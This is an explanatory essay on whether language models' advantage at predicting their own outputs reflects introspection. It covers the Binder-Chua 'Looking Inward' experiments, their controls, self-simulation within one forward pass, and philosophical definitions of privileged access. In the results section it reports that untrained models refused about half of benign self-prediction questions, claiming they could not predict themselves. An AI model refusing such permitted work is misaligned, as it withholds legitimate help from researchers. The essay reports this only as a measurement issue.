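# Why a model's advantage at predicting itself does not rule out self-simulation

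## The experiment: a model predicts itself and a second model is trained to predict it

Most of what a large language model says about its own behaviour is hard to check, but anyone with access to the model can check its self-predictions. An experimenter describes a prompt and asks the model for some fact about the response it would give, then gives it the prompt and compares the prediction with the actual response. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that several models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did after training on thousands of records of that behaviour. They took this as evidence of introspection, specifically of privileged access, which is a way of knowing about a system that is available to the system but not to an outside observer.

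Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) released the paper as a preprint in October 2024 and published a revised version the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Whether its main result supports a claim about introspection depends on exactly what the self-predicting model had that the other model lacked.

### Terms, and one example

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model runs its whole input once through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. The output depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To write a longer response, the model adds the new token to its input and runs again. Some models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets them spread a problem over many forward passes and read back their earlier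 results. Without a chain of thought, a model has to produce a one-token answer in a single forward pass.

Finetuning trains an already trained model further on a fairly small set of inputs, each paired with the desired output. This adjusts the weights to make such outputs more likely. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from all possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

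In an example from Binder and colleagues, an experimenter gives a model the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and the model answers "Togo". The prompt given directly to the model is called the object-level prompt, and the response serves as the ground truth. "Togo" is correct only because this model gives that answer, and another model may well give a different one. In a separate conversation that doesn't include the first exchange, the experimenter asks a hypothetical question, which quotes the country prompt and asks for the second character of the response the model would give. The correct answer is "o". The second character is a behaviour property, a fact that can be computed from a response, and the model has to produce it without first writing "Togo".

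The hypothetical question asks about a property of the response, such as its second character, because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the words around the quoted prompt and simply answer the prompt. Identifying the second character takes at least one further step.

Asking only for the second character of an answer also discards information. In the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the forum post that presented the work, one of the paper's authors used the same country sequence with "Honduras" as the model's answer, and its second character is also "o". A predictor can therefore be marked correct when it expects the wrong country, or when it has learned only that "o" is a common second letter in this model's answers. Any accuracy figure needs a baseline that allows for this.

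### How the comparison works

Binder and colleagues run a target model, such as Meta's open-weight Llama 70B, on object-level prompts at temperature 0, record its responses and compute behaviour properties from them. Each record becomes a training example, with the hypothetical question as the input and the property as the desired output. They then finetune the target model on about 30,000 of these examples, going through the data only once to limit memorisation. The finetuned model is the self-predictor, M1.

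The training prompts come from six datasets:

- Wikipedia sentences to complete
- sequences of countries
- sequences of colours
- dilemmas about making money
- dilemmas about gaining power
- science questions from the ARC multiple-choice test

The test uses six other datasets, which are kept out of training. They contain story sentences to complete, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, dilemmas about short-term gain, dilemmas about self-preservation, and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

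The test uses unfamiliar prompts but the same behaviour properties as training. In an example from Binder and colleagues' conference poster, a model trained to predict the second character of Wikipedia completions is then tested on the second character of an animal's name. Besides single characters and single words of the response, the properties include whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether a multiple-choice answer falls within a named pair of options, and whether a choice fits a described stance such as wealth-seeking. The team left out several harder properties from earlier experiments, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write, because most models could not beat the baseline on them. This is reasonable for a study of which model predicts better, since neither can have an advantage on a task that neither can do. But it means the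 average accuracies describe a set of tasks chosen partly because models could do them.

The team then finetunes a different model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the cross-predictor, M2. M2 trains on the same number and mix of hypothetical questions as M1, with M1's behaviour as the correct answers. To test them, the team asks both models the same questions about unseen prompts and scores their answers against what M1 does when given those prompts directly. The self-prediction advantage is M1's accuracy minus M2's.

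M2 learns from the behaviour of the finetuned M1, because training a model to answer hypothetical questions also slightly changes how it answers ordinary ones. After finetuning, Llama might complete the country sequence with a different country than before. The test measures behaviour after finetuning, so an M2 trained on the original Llama would have learned some answers that M1 no longer gives. Training M2 on M1 avoids this problem. It should even favour M2 a little, as Binder and colleagues point out, because M1's own training examples date from before the change.

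M2 does not get the rest of M1's training data, the huge body of text from which Llama first learned. The team assumes that examples of M1's behaviour are roughly as useful for predicting M1.

Neither model may use a chain of thought. With one, a model could write "Togo" and then copy out the second letter, which Binder and colleagues consider too easy to be informative. Both models are compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common value for each model, dataset and property. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, answering "even" to every question scores 80%, and self-prediction that scores no higher counts as a failure.

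Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a similar design earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained each of two models to predict which trivia questions it and the other model would get right, and found that only one had an advantage at predicting itself.

### Results

Before any finetuning, the models predicted themselves poorly. GPT-4o was right on 32.6% of the hypothetical questions, Llama 70B on 26.4% and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 16.3%, which is about what the most-common-answer baseline achieves. After self-prediction training, their accuracy on the held-out datasets was 49.4%, 48.5% and 37.3%, respectively.

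Some of that rise probably comes from models refusing less often. Binder and colleagues count each refusal as an error. They report that untrained models refuse about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, while finetuned models nearly always answer. The "before" figures therefore understate, by an unknown amount, how well the untrained models could have predicted themselves had they tried. This does not affect the comparison between M1 and M2, because both were finetuned.

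The averages also cover tasks of very different difficulty. For two of the models, self-prediction accuracy on held-out datasets broke down like this:

| Behaviour property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
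| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Among named options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Before training, GPT-4o scored 40.4% on even or odd, which is worse than random guessing, probably because it refused some questions. The 92.3% at the bottom of the table is not very informative, because the question has only two possible answers and one may be much more common. The second character, the property in the country example, is a better guide. Both models' accuracy on it rose from about one in five to about one in two. On the third word, their accuracy stayed near zero.

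The main finding is that M1 predicted its own behaviour more accurately than M2 did. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. With the roles exchanged, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama reached 36.6%. The advantages were about 17 and 13 percentage points. For these two models and GPT-4, the advantage appeared across most datasets and properties. It also appeared on new prompts from the six datasets that the models had trained on, where M2's training should have helped it most.

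GPT-3.5 was the exception, with a statistically significant but negligible advantage of 0.8 points on the held-out datasets and none on the training datasets. Binder and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 being generally weak. It struggles with properties such as the second character of its response, so a more capable model may predict it better than it predicts itself.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would be in newer ones.

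### Checks on the cross-predictor

Binder and colleagues tested three possible mundane explanations for the 17-point gap, namely that M2 was a worse model, had too little data, or misunderstood the task.

The experiment controlled for general ability by training pairs in both directions. If Llama were better at this sort of question, or if the finetuning service used for Llama worked better than OpenAI's, Llama should also have beaten GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o, but it scored 13 points lower. Each model was the best predictor of itself and a mediocre predictor of the other, which a difference in general ability can't explain. The same comparison counts against the idea that M1's behaviour follows a simple rule, such as repeating the last item of a sequence, because GPT-4o is the stronger model by most measures and could have learned such a rule from 30,000 examples.

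GPT-4o might have predicted Llama poorly because it had too little data, so the team trained it on increasing numbers of examples. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 34.7% with 5,000 and 35.2% with 10,000, then stopped rising (34.5% with 20,000 and 35.1% with 30,000). GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off similarly at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. More examples of the same kind would probably not close the gap, though a different training method, which these results don't test, might do better. With 30,000 examples, GPT-4o predicted Llama with 35.1% accuracy in this series and 31.8% in the main comparison, so about three points seem to depend on the particulars of a run. It is safer to put Llama's advantage at between 13 and 17 points than to rely on the larger figure.

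The hypothetical questions ask what "you" would answer, and M2 received them in that form even though the correct answers described M1. A commenter under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* worried that second-person questions might favour the model they are true of. The preprint has only a footnote on this. For the conference version, Binder and colleagues ran a test in which GPT-4o learned to predict GPT-4 from questions worded with "another model" instead of "you". Its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy. Changing the pronoun therefore closed less than one point of the nearly 14-point gap, at least for this pair; the team did not report the same test for Llama.

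A last rival explanation is that M1 had already memorised facts about itself, perhaps from text about earlier versions of the model, and that finetuning merely taught it to use them. Binder and colleagues argue against this by citing the weak scores before training, when only GPT-4o beat the baseline, and only slightly. This seems the least conclusive of their checks, because a model that refuses half the questions will score badly whatever it has memorised. They also compared each untrained model's predictions with the behaviour of all the models. Llama and GPT-4o predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no notable advantage of this kind. Still, memorised facts probably wouldn't help much with the test itself, since few texts can have recorded which animal Llama names after a sheep, a lion and a cow.

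The advantage is real for these models, and ability, quantity of data and choice of pronoun do not explain it. But every one of these checks leaves the same difference between the two predictors in place. M1 contains the weights that turn "Laos, Peru, Fiji" into "Togo". When the hypothetical question quotes that prompt, M1 processes it with those weights, and if "Togo" is computed somewhere in the layers, M1 then only has to find its second letter. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism and call it self-simulation. M2 processes the same words with other weights, which may lead to "Honduras" or "Mali". It could not run the prompt through M1, so it has only the regularities learned from its training examples to get from there to M1's answer. A larger training set adds regularities, and a changed pronoun specifies whose answer to predict, but neither gives M2 the weights of M1. When the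 roles are exchanged, M2 is the model that has the relevant weights.

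## What self-simulation is and how much of it fits in one forward pass

Self-simulation takes two steps. Given a hypothetical question about an object-level prompt P, the model computes the response it would give to P, written M1(P), and then computes the requested property g of that response. In the country example, M1(P) is "Togo" and the answer, g(M1(P)), is "o".

Binder and colleagues propose self-simulation only as a hypothesis. They measured how well the models predicted behavior and left the mechanism to later research. The hypothesis is attractive because M1 needs no description of itself, only a way to use its response to P without printing it.

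### An example, layer by layer

Binder and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical question that quotes the prompt "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the response. If M1 would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

The model represents each token of the question as a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. Attention, one part of each layer, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest of the layer processes each token's list separately. On the self-simulation hypothesis, the activations at some middle layer n encode "Fuji", although the word has not appeared in the text, and the next k layers convert it into "u", which the model outputs as its next token. The letters n and k are placeholders because the team did not locate either step in a real model.

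The conversion is difficult because the model handles a word like "Fuji" as one or a few tokens rather than as letters, so it must have learned the spelling separately. Chaining two steps is also difficult in itself. Binder and colleagues cite earlier research in which models struggled to combine two pieces of knowledge without a chain of thought.

### Rerunning the prompt, writing the answer out, and simulating it silently

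There are three ways to get from the prompt to the second character of M1's response, and only one of them is self-simulation in the sense used here.

An experimenter can send P to M1 again in a new conversation and look at the second character. At temperature 0, this reproduces the original response, apart from numerical noise. A co-author of the paper said in the forum discussion that OpenAI's models are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0, probably because of how the service groups requests. The team sampled repeatedly to allow for this, but it still limits the accuracy of any predictor of those models to somewhat below 100%. Anyone who can query M1 can rerun it, so this method requires no special access.

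If the experiment had allowed a chain of thought, M1 could also have written the answer out there and copied the letter from it. This would only have approximated a rerun, because the conversation would also have contained a question about second characters.

Without a chain of thought, M1 has to do both steps in the forward pass that produces the first token of its reply. This can only approximate a rerun, for two reasons.

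One difference between a direct run and a hypothetical question is the context. In a direct run, P is the whole user message, and M1's next token begins its response to P. In a typical hypothetical question from the experiment, P follows a line telling the model that it was previously asked this question. After P come a request for the second character of the response, an example in which the response "abc" would give "b", and an instruction to reply with only that character. A token's activations depend on all the text before it, so M1 processes even the words of P a little differently than in a direct run. At the end of the question, where M1 has to reply, the text calls for a single letter rather than a country. When M1 is nearly indifferent between two countries, these small differences can change which one it picks, and it would then report the second letter of the wrong country.

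The other reason is the limited number of layers. In a direct run, M1 can use all its layers to settle on "Fuji", because it only needs the word at the top. In the hypothetical question, it has to settle on "Fuji" early enough for the remaining layers to find the second letter. If it does so only in the last few layers, there may be too few left to find the letter. If the layers that could find the letter are below the one where "Fuji" appears, M1 can't go back and use them, because information moves only upwards within a forward pass.

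### How far M1 is from an exact rerun

An exact rerun followed by a correct reading of the property would score close to 100%. The trained models averaged around 50% or less, so M1 is far from doing an exact rerun. Some correct answers must be lucky guesses, so M1 probably completes both steps correctly on fewer than half of the questions. These results cover only 2024 models and one mix of properties, so they don't establish a limit on what self-simulation could achieve.

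The second step, extracting a property from the response, seems to cause much of the trouble. One author said in the forum discussion that models did much better when asked to reproduce their whole response. GPT-3.5 in particular could reproduce its behaviour fairly well but had difficulty extracting a property from it. The comparison puts the silent method at a slight disadvantage, because a model that reproduces its response may simply be answering the quoted prompt, with a new forward pass for every token.

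Binder and colleagues also report how accuracy changed for questions about later parts of the response. These figures are all for trained models. They come from a separate breakdown, so a few differ by a point or two from those given earlier.

| Part of the response | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First character | 58.4% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 41.9% |
| Second character | 49.3% | 57.6% | 47.7% | 32.4% |
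| Third character | 38.7% | 48.4% | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| First word | 61.6% | 41.6% | 67.3% | 45.6% |
| Second word | 15.1% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Third word | 8.6% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 3.1% |

Naming the first word requires hardly any second step, yet Llama got it wrong about a third of the time. Many of its errors therefore seem to arise in the first step, before spelling. Spelling probably adds some more. For three of the four models, first-character accuracy is three to four points lower than first-word accuracy. If spelling added no errors, it should be at least as high, because a model with the right first word would also have the right first character, and even a wrong word sometimes begins with the right letter. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 shows the opposite pattern and the two rows may not cover exactly the same prompts.

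Accuracy falls gradually from the first character to the third, but drops sharply from the first word to the second. Self-simulation in a single forward pass would produce this pattern. When a word is a single token, one pass determines all its letters. The second word depends on the first, and the model normally writes the first word before running again to get the second. A model that has to answer immediately can't run again.

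However, a predictor that simulates nothing might show the same collapse, because later words vary more and are harder to guess. Knowing whether M2's accuracy collapses in the same place would help, but the cross-prediction results that Binder and colleagues break down by property do not include the second word.

The collapse may also be specific to their prompts. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models without special training to predict a given word of their own response to open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored 55.8% and a newer Llama 70B scored 60.4%. The paper's main text describes word positions from one to ten, but its appendix gives only the first three. Even if only the first three were tested, the corresponding averages from the table above would be only about 28% for GPT-4o and Llama. The simpler explanation for the higher scores is that replies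 to open-ended questions often begin with stock phrases, which would make the second and third words guessable. It is also possible that one forward pass contains more information about later words than the table suggests.

### Failures on long responses

If M1 has to simulate its response in one forward pass, it should fail to predict properties that only appear late in a long response. Several of the harder properties that Binder and colleagues dropped after early experiments are like this. They include the name of the main character, a detective, in a story of about 500 words, whether a short film review would be positive or negative, and how many words an explanation of photosynthesis would have.

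The detective's name is the clearest case. At temperature 0, M1's story, including the name, is fixed apart from numerical noise. But M1 arrives at the name by writing the words before it, each of which depends on the previous ones, and no single forward pass goes through that sequence. M1 could still guess a name it often gives to detectives, but an outside observer could also learn that pattern from M1's past behaviour.

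A model could answer the film review question correctly without simulating the text. A commenter in the forum discussion argued that a model with real knowledge of itself should do well on such questions. If it tends to dislike violent films, it could predict a negative review of a slasher film without composing one, just as a person could. On this argument, M1's failure is evidence against it having a usable picture of its own tastes, and is what we would expect if it can only make predictions by simulating the response and examining the result. However, the team's example is an obscure Peruvian drama, and a model may have no settled opinion about a film it has barely encountered.

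The length question is less informative. In the published example, the options are 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20 words, and more than 20. Almost any paragraph on photosynthesis has more than 20 words, so always guessing the most common answer would be right nearly every time.

Response length can't explain all the failures. The team also asked models whether their answer to a multiple-choice question would be correct, whether a hint in the prompt had influenced them, and whether they would change their answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Although the response in these tasks is a single letter, GPT-4o scored between 47% and 55% on the yes-or-no questions, whether it had been trained on self-prediction, on similar tasks, or on neither.

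Self-simulation can also account for these results, though less directly. To tell whether a hint influenced its answer, M1 would have to simulate its response both with and without the hint in one pass, then compare the two. To tell whether its answer is correct, M1 would need some measure of its own confidence in addition to the simulated answer, because that answer is already its best guess and doesn't reveal its own errors.

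Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found a similar boundary in *Strangers to Themselves*, where they finetuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. Training on individual prompts made the models better at predicting their responses to individual prompts, but not at predicting rates of behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the forward pass that produces a response also represents that response's properties, so finetuning can connect those properties to the output. No single forward pass represents a rate across many situations, so they think finetuning has nothing to connect in that case. This is an interpretation, and they did not look for the connection inside the models.

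The one apparent exception comes from Naphade and colleagues. They had models reason in writing about 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and averaged the probabilities the models gave each action over ten attempts. They then asked the models to predict these probabilities without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were.

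GPT-5.2 cannot have worked through a long argument in a few forward passes, so it must have had some other way of improving on its immediate answer. For example, it may have learned how written reasoning usually changes a model's verdict. That knowledge needn't be specific to GPT-5.2, and using it would not be self-simulation.

### The objection that the model only answers a rephrased question

Several people in the forum discussion doubted that M1 was doing anything unusual. In the most developed version of this objection, a commenter argued that finetuning teaches M1 to ignore the words "suppose you were asked". M1 would then treat a question about the second character of its hypothetical response as a question about the second character of the answer, and solve it like any other two-step question. The commenter compared this to asking for the name of the 42nd US president's mother, which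 some models can answer without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, M1 does better than M2 simply because M1 is more likely than any other model to answer a slightly reworded prompt the way M1 answered the original.

The paper's authors gave three replies:

- Before finetuning, models are poor at predicting themselves, which would be odd if the hypothetical question were just a rephrasing.
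- The model can't get by with repeating its answer, because it has to produce "o" where the direct prompt produces "Honduras".
- Any capable model can work out who the president's mother was from facts in its training data. M2 can't work out M1's next country in this way, even after training on M1's behaviour.

The first reply partly counters the claim that the two questions are equivalent for every model. It is weaker against the claim about finetuning, because the commenter thought that untrained models get confused by the hypothetical and that training removes the confusion. The many refusals before training fit this view well. The second reply is correct, but the objection already includes a second step. The third reply shows that M1 has something M2 lacks, but this is also part of the objection, in the claim that M1 will tend to answer the same prompt in the same way.

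One author conceded that the words "if you were asked" may not matter and that the important part is the question about the property. Another thought it quite possible that the direct and hypothetical answers come from similar processes, and asked whether the critics meant self-simulation.

The objection's account of what happens in the layers does not seem to differ from self-simulation. On both accounts, M1's weights turn the quoted prompt into "Togo", and later layers turn "Togo" into "o". The disagreement is mostly about the word "simulation". The commenter took it to mean that the model contains a detailed model of itself, which it could also consult about its tastes and habits. The definition that Binder and colleagues use does not require such a self-model. A weather program simulates the weather with a separate model of it, whereas M1 begins its normal computation and stops before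 printing the result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes the property to an ordinary first-order computation rather than a representation of one, which matters for whether to call this introspection.

The two accounts could lead to different predictions if M1's response to a prompt differed from the answer it had computed. Suppose M1 tended to write a polite phrase before naming a country. The second character of its response would then come from the polite phrase, while a model that had merely learned to drop the hypothetical framing might give the second character of the country's name. The existing results can't distinguish the two accounts in this way, because the object-level prompts usually include an instruction to give only the answer, and the team excluded prompts on which the model's response broke the instructions.

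Naphade and colleagues provide some evidence that training on direct prompts can carry over to questions about the model's own response. They took 500 questions from a public instruction dataset and finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer them with particular first or second words drawn from 50 randomly generated labels. They then asked the model questions that had not appeared in its training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" It gave the trained labels more often than before finetuning, for both first and second words. The paper shows the size of the effect only in a chart.

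The labels were random, so the model could not have used general knowledge to predict them. The experiment therefore shows that learning a new response can also change the model's prediction of its own response. Naphade and colleagues present this as explaining how models come to introspect without explicit training.

For first words, though, the rephrasing objection applies in full. If the model overlooks the added question and answers the original one as it was trained to, its first word will be the correct label. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking for properties. The result for second words is somewhat stronger, since the model has to skip the word that would come first. But the experimenters allowed it to output only the 50 labels, so a general tendency to produce a certain label after a certain question might have been enough.

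Naphade and colleagues say they ruled out self-simulation by forbidding a chain of thought. They use the term for simulation written out as text, so their claim does not cover simulation that a model does without writing it out.

### Replacing the unspoken answer

Accuracy figures and patterns of failure cannot establish that M1 computes "Fuji" as a step toward outputting "u". A more direct test is to change the representation of "Fuji" inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly.

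Researchers can locate information inside a model with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example. A model is told that the actor will see the student, and it must then complete a sentence saying that the student will be seen by someone. The correct answer is "actor". In another run, the actor is replaced by a linguist. The experimenter copies the activations at one layer and one token from the linguist run into the same place in the actor run. If the model now answers "linguist", those activations carried the information that determined its answer. In early layers, the swap changes the answer to "linguist" when it is made at the word for the person, and in late layers when it is made at the final token, which shows roughly where the information is at each stage.

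For self-prediction, an experimenter would start with two hypothetical questions that differ only in the quoted prompt. Say M1 would respond "Fuji" to one prompt and "Everest" to the other. The experimenter looks for a middle layer where the unspoken answer can be read from the activations. One common method is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to see which word ranks highest. The experimenter then replaces the activations for "Fuji" with those for "Everest" and lets the run continue.

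If M1 simulates its response and reads off the letter, its answer should change from "u" to "v". If it still answers "u", either the experimenter replaced the wrong activations or M1 got the letter some other way. The experimenter should make the swap at a layer where the activations encode "Everest" but not yet "v", because otherwise the swap would just paste in the final answer. Repeating the swap with questions about other properties would help, since it should also change the reported first letter from "F" to "E" and the answer to whether the response starts with a vowel from "no" to "yes".

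*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls the general requirement grounding. A report about an internal property is grounded if changing the property would change the report. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested a weaker test, which compares M1's activations on the direct prompt with those on the hypothetical question. Similar activations would be consistent with self-simulation but would not show that M1 uses them to answer the hypothetical question.

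No published study of self-prediction appears to have made this swap. It is feasible in principle because the weights of Llama 70B are public. Binder and colleagues suggested studying the mechanism in open-weight models. For now, the most relevant evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of self-report.

The closest of these gives a reason for caution. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, finetuned small models to report their own internal values, such as how strongly a neuron was active at a given word. On new text, the reports matched the actual values well. The team then overwrote the neuron's value during the run and checked whether the report changed to match. It sometimes did for neurons in early layers, with a correlation of up to 0.86 between the new value and the report. For neurons in late layers,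 the reports were no better than chance at any word but the last. Tests on attention weights and learned features gave similar results.

Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals correlated with it, and the value itself did not affect the report. When the team included overwritten values in the training, the reports began to track those values, including at word positions the models had not been trained on, but not for new neurons or layers.

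M1 could be bypassing "Fuji" in a similar way. It might get from a sentence about mountain summits to "u" through other activations that tend to accompany "Fuji", without ever settling on the word. Those activations would still be M1's own, so M1 could still have an advantage over M2. The self-prediction advantage is therefore compatible with self-simulation but does not establish it. However, bypass may be less likely when a model reports its answer to a prompt than when it reports the activity of one of its neurons, because it computes answers all the time but ordinarily has no use for reporting a neuron's activity.

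Two other experiments suggest that swaps of this kind can work for words a model has yet to write. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line of a rhyming couplet, and Qwen3 models then continued the couplet. When they replaced the activations for "bliss" with those for "joy", for instance, the continuation ended in "toy". The effect was close to zero in the two smallest models, appeared at 4 billion parameters and grew stronger in larger models. Activations at one point in the text can evidently influence a word several tokens later, so the limit of one forward pass is not absolute. But the experiment shows only that the swap changed what the model wrote, because the researchers didn't ask the model to report a property of the rhyme in advance.

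*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tests something closer to self-report. A model answered a question and then had to say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The researchers replaced the model's stored activations for the user's question, which seem to hold the topic it intended to write about. In all eight subject areas tested, they could make the model wrongly report tampering with its answer, although in some areas only if they made the replacement at the right moment. The report therefore depended partly on an internal record of what the model was going to say. However, that record concerned a broad topic, and the model could compare it with an answer already on the page. In self-prediction, M1 has no written answer to compare with and would have to get a specific letter from a specific unspoken word.

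## What "privileged access" means and whether self-simulation counts as a case of it

Even if researchers agreed that M1 computes "Togo" as a step toward outputting "o", they could disagree about whether M1 has privileged access, because they define the term differently. Self-simulation clearly counts as privileged access under one definition but not under another, because an outsider could repeat the process with less computation and better results.

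### Better access and different access

Philosophers use "privileged access" in at least two senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, it can mean that what people know about their own minds is especially secure, or that they sometimes learn it by a method that works only on their own minds. Some philosophers keep "privileged" for the first sense and call the second "peculiar" access. Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* illustrates peculiar access with an itch. I learn that you have an itch from your behaviour, a recent insect bite or what you tell me, but I need none of these to learn that I have one.

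*Self-Knowledge and Transparency* points out that neither kind of access implies the other. A person may know their own habits better than their friends do simply because they have observed themselves for longer, which is better access by an ordinary method. A method that works only on oneself could still be wrong most of the time. In people, though, the peculiar method presumably explains the greater security.

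M1's self-predictions are right only about half the time, so they aren't especially secure, just more accurate than M2's. Running one's own weights on the quoted prompt could count as a peculiar method. But the self-prediction advantage is a difference in accuracy, so it measures better access directly, and researchers have to infer the different method from it.

### Facts that another model does not report

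Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that one cannot derive, logically or inductively, from one's training data alone. They test for it with a closely related criterion. M1 accesses a fact F by introspection if:

1. M1 correctly reports F when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

In the country example, F is the fact that the second character of M1's response is "o". M1 simulates the response and reports F, while M2, which has learned from records of M1's behaviour, predicts "Mali" and answers "a". Self-simulation counts as privileged access because the definition leaves open how M1 arrives at F, as long as F is not in the training data and does not follow from it. Binder and colleagues can therefore propose self-simulation as the mechanism of introspection without weakening their claim.

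A commenter in the forum discussion objected to the phrase "cannot derive", arguing that the whole model is in a sense derived from its training data, so every fact about its outputs is too. A co-author replied that training also depends on chance, including the random values that the weights start from. He granted that someone who knew those values could in principle reproduce the model with an enormous amount of computation, but said that M2 falls well short of this. In practice, then, "cannot derive" means that a particular M2 did not derive the fact. Binder and colleagues accept that such a failure is informative but does not prove that no derivation exists.

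Their criterion is also narrower than their experiment. It requires M2 to be stronger than M1, which is true when GPT-4o predicts Llama but not when Llama predicts GPT-4o. And it applies to one fact at a time, while the results are averages. GPT-4o correctly reported nearly a third of the facts about Llama. On a literal reading of the criterion, Llama did not introspect on any of those, even if it found them by the same process as the rest. This probably matters little for the overall finding, but it shows that the criterion tests for an advantage over another model and reveals little about what goes on inside M1.

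### Reports that an outsider cannot match at the same cost

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, instead define a system as introspecting when it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Running the same process on less efficient hardware does not change the amount of computation.

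Song and colleagues proposed this in response to a "lightweight" definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, on which a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. As a counterexample, Song and colleagues describe an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. Their temperature caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so the report meets the lightweight definition, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. The objection matters partly because people want models to introspect so that they might not have to evaluate models from outside, and a report that an outsider could produce by the same method doesn't save any of that work.

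Whether self-simulation passes this test depends on what the outsider may do.

Suppose first that the outsider may run M1 once on the object-level prompt. Self-simulation then gives M1 no advantage in reliability or computation. At temperature 0, M1 answers "Togo", and the outsider looks at the second letter. The outsider is right nearly every time, while M1's self-prediction is right about half the time. The outsider also needs less computation, because the hypothetical question contains the whole object-level prompt plus several lines of instructions. If "Togo" takes two tokens, the outsider has to run M1 a second time, but processing one extra token takes less computation than processing those instructions.

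Song and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a model answers a question about its temperature setting by generating some text internally and judging how random it looks. They argue that a third party could do the same by prompting the model, so the method would lack the practical benefits of introspection.

The result could be different for long responses. To learn the detective's name in a 500-word story, the outsider may have to run M1 hundreds of times, once per token. A model that could give the name immediately, and more reliably than any outsider with the same small amount of computation, would introspect by this definition. But self-simulation in one forward pass should fail on such questions, and most models did fail on them. Naphade and colleagues found a better candidate for introspection: GPT-5.2 anticipated the outcome of its own written reasoning without doing the reasoning.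 This would count as introspection only if no other model could anticipate that outcome equally well with the same amount of computation.

If the outsider is not allowed to run M1 and has only other models and records of M1's past behaviour, M1 predicts itself better than the outsider does, as Llama did compared with GPT-4o. This result is provisional because the definition covers any process that uses the same amount of compute or less, and the experiment tried only a few. It is also unclear whether 30,000 records of M1's behaviour count as special knowledge. If they do, the permitted outsiders are weaker than M2, and M1's advantage is larger.

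Song and colleagues seem to have the more powerful outsider in mind, since the third party in their example prompts the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also reads them as allowing an observer to sample the model's behaviour. Yet in their conclusion, Song and colleagues credit Binder and colleagues with evidence of privileged self-access. This is hard to reconcile with their definition unless the outsider is simply another model that reads the same text, which is the kind of outsider they use in their experiment on temperature settings. Self-simulation can therefore meet the standard used in their experiment but fail the one in their definition.

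The definition is also hard to apply to self-prediction because it covers information about internal states, while self-predictions are about behaviour. One could say that the "Togo" in the middle layers, which M1 does not output, is the internal state it reports on. Without a reading like this, the definition doesn't apply to self-prediction at all.

### Using a state and representing it

*Can LLMs Introspect?* treats privileged access as necessary for introspection but not sufficient. It sets two conditions:

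- **Privileged access:** the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation:** the model produces the report from a representation that is about its own first-order states, meaning the states it uses to do the task.

The paper counts self-simulation as privileged access because an external observer cannot recover the simulated response from the prompt. This assumes that the observer cannot run M1, since the prompt and weights determine M1's response at temperature 0. The paper does not consider self-simulation second-order, because M1 extracts the letter from the answer it has computed and does not need to represent that it has computed that answer.

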